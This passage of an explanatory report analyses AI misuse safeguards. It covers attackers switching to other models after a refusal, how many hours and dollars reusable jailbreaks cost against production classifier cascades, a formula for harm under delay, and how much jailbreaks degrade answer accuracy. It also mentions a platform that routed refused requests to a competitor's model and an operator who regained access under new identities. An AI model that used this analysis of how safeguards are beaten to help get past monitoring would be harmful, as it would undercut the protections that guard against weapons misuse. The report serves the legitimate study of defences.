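Attackers may also respond to a monitor by switching to another model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that someone refused by one model will probably try several others. Some models are easy to misuse. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI found that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98–100% of the time. Enforcement against cybercrime has similarly pushed some attacks to other countries.

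Anthropic saw this kind of adaptation in the chikungunya case. The platform's developers built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator regained access within days and was soon developing the platform on new subscriptions under different identities.

Displacement reduces the value of a monitor without necessarily removing it. Suppose a share g of blocked attackers give up, and the rest move to a model that is u times as useful to them. The share of harm averted is

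g + (1 − g) · (1 − u)

If 40% of blocked attackers give up and the rest switch to an alternative that is half as useful, blocking averts 70% of the harm. If the alternative is just as useful, blocking averts 40%. The bird flu researcher's case shows the benefit of a weaker alternative, because the researcher had to use Claude's weakest models, and Anthropic judged their help to be mainly clerical.

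### Measuring attackers' effort

A detection rate does not show how much work an evasion took, so several groups measure the time or money it takes. The AI Security Institute reports that the expert time needed to find a reusable jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, a difference that a pass-or-fail test would have missed. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models and attributes it to engineering investment rather than greater model intelligence.

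FAR.AI estimates that $58 was enough to develop a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that worked across every domain it tested. For Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, it estimates that such a jailbreak would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. These figures assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools. For some models, expertise increased the number of reusable jailbreaks about tenfold.

Anthropic's red-teaming of its cascade is the most detailed test of a production system that includes a probe. Paid testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found one such vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,736 hours. They had found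 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older two-classifier system.

That is a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts, down from 0.019. The new system may well be stronger, but one discovery is too few for a firm comparison. At the old rate, testers would have expected 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

If testers find vulnerabilities at a constant rate, the same result implies that their chance of finding at least one in t hours is roughly 1 − exp(−t / 1,736).

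| Hours spent | Estimated chance of success | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.01–3% |
| 100 | 6% | 0.1–27% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 1–96% |

The successful tester needed 30 hours, but an attacker cannot know in advance who will succeed that quickly. At $50 an hour, 1,736 hours would cost about $87,000, though the success rate is uncertain enough that the figure could be as low as $16,000. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so a novice may or may not be able to afford to break the system.

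Experts could do better than these testers. No one in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got all eight questions answered despite Anthropic's earlier cascade of two text classifiers. Outside experts did, although Cunningham and colleagues say it took substantial effort and automated tools. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because real attackers may work much harder. It adds that more research is needed on how the difficulty of an attack relates to overall risk.

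Clymer and colleagues propose one way to do that. Let Q be the number of requests an attacker makes per day, and E(r) the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. The attacker reaches the same chance of success as with an unprotected model, only later:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The expected annual harm is then

a · D · ∫ p_protected(t) · w(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a successful one, and w(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work. Subtracting the harm expected without any AI model gives the harm that the model adds.

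Suppose a project needs 90 answers at three a day, and the time attackers will work before giving up follows an exponential distribution with an average of 30 days. With no safeguards, the project would take 30 days and 37% of attackers would finish. If each answer took four extra hours to obtain, the project would take 75 days, at eight hours a day, and only 8% would finish. But if 30 hours of work produced one jailbreak that unlocked every answer, the project would take 34 days and 32% would finish. Safeguards therefore lose most of their value when attackers have to do the extra work only once, and almost all of it when someone else publishes the jailbreak.

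Providers can limit that loss by repairing the weakness quickly. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit after a reusable jailbreak appeared, so a repair within one month was fast enough. They call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs and say the approach is hard to justify for harms that need only a few requests.

### The cost in answer quality

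Evasion can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks, of types that had evaded Anthropic's older classifiers, on graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, 32.3% under the first attack and 49% under the second. Guessing would give 25%, so the model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about 49% under the second.

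These losses compound over a long project. If a project needed ten correct answers in a row, and each was correct with the probability measured in the test, the chance of getting all ten would be about 1 in 20 without an attack, 1 in 1,250 under the milder attack and 1 in 81,000 under the harsher one. An attack can therefore evade the monitor and still be of little use to a novice who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

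Patient or well-funded attackers can tolerate this loss of accuracy. They can check answers against the literature, consult specialists or run laboratory tests, so one wrong answer does not ruin the project. Cunningham and colleagues also infer from the large difference between the two attacks that attackers can probably find others that reduce accuracy less.

The concealment that Anthropic reported in September 2026 need not have made Claude's answers any worse. The users in its five biology cases, whom Anthropic does not accuse of intending harm, hid their locations or identities, and one asked Claude to keep the toxins in a progress report vague. A request that closely resembles ordinary research needs no disguise that would confuse the model, so making attacks harder to disguise does little against someone who sends such requests. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic's staff investigated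 further partly because of the setting, a military research institute.
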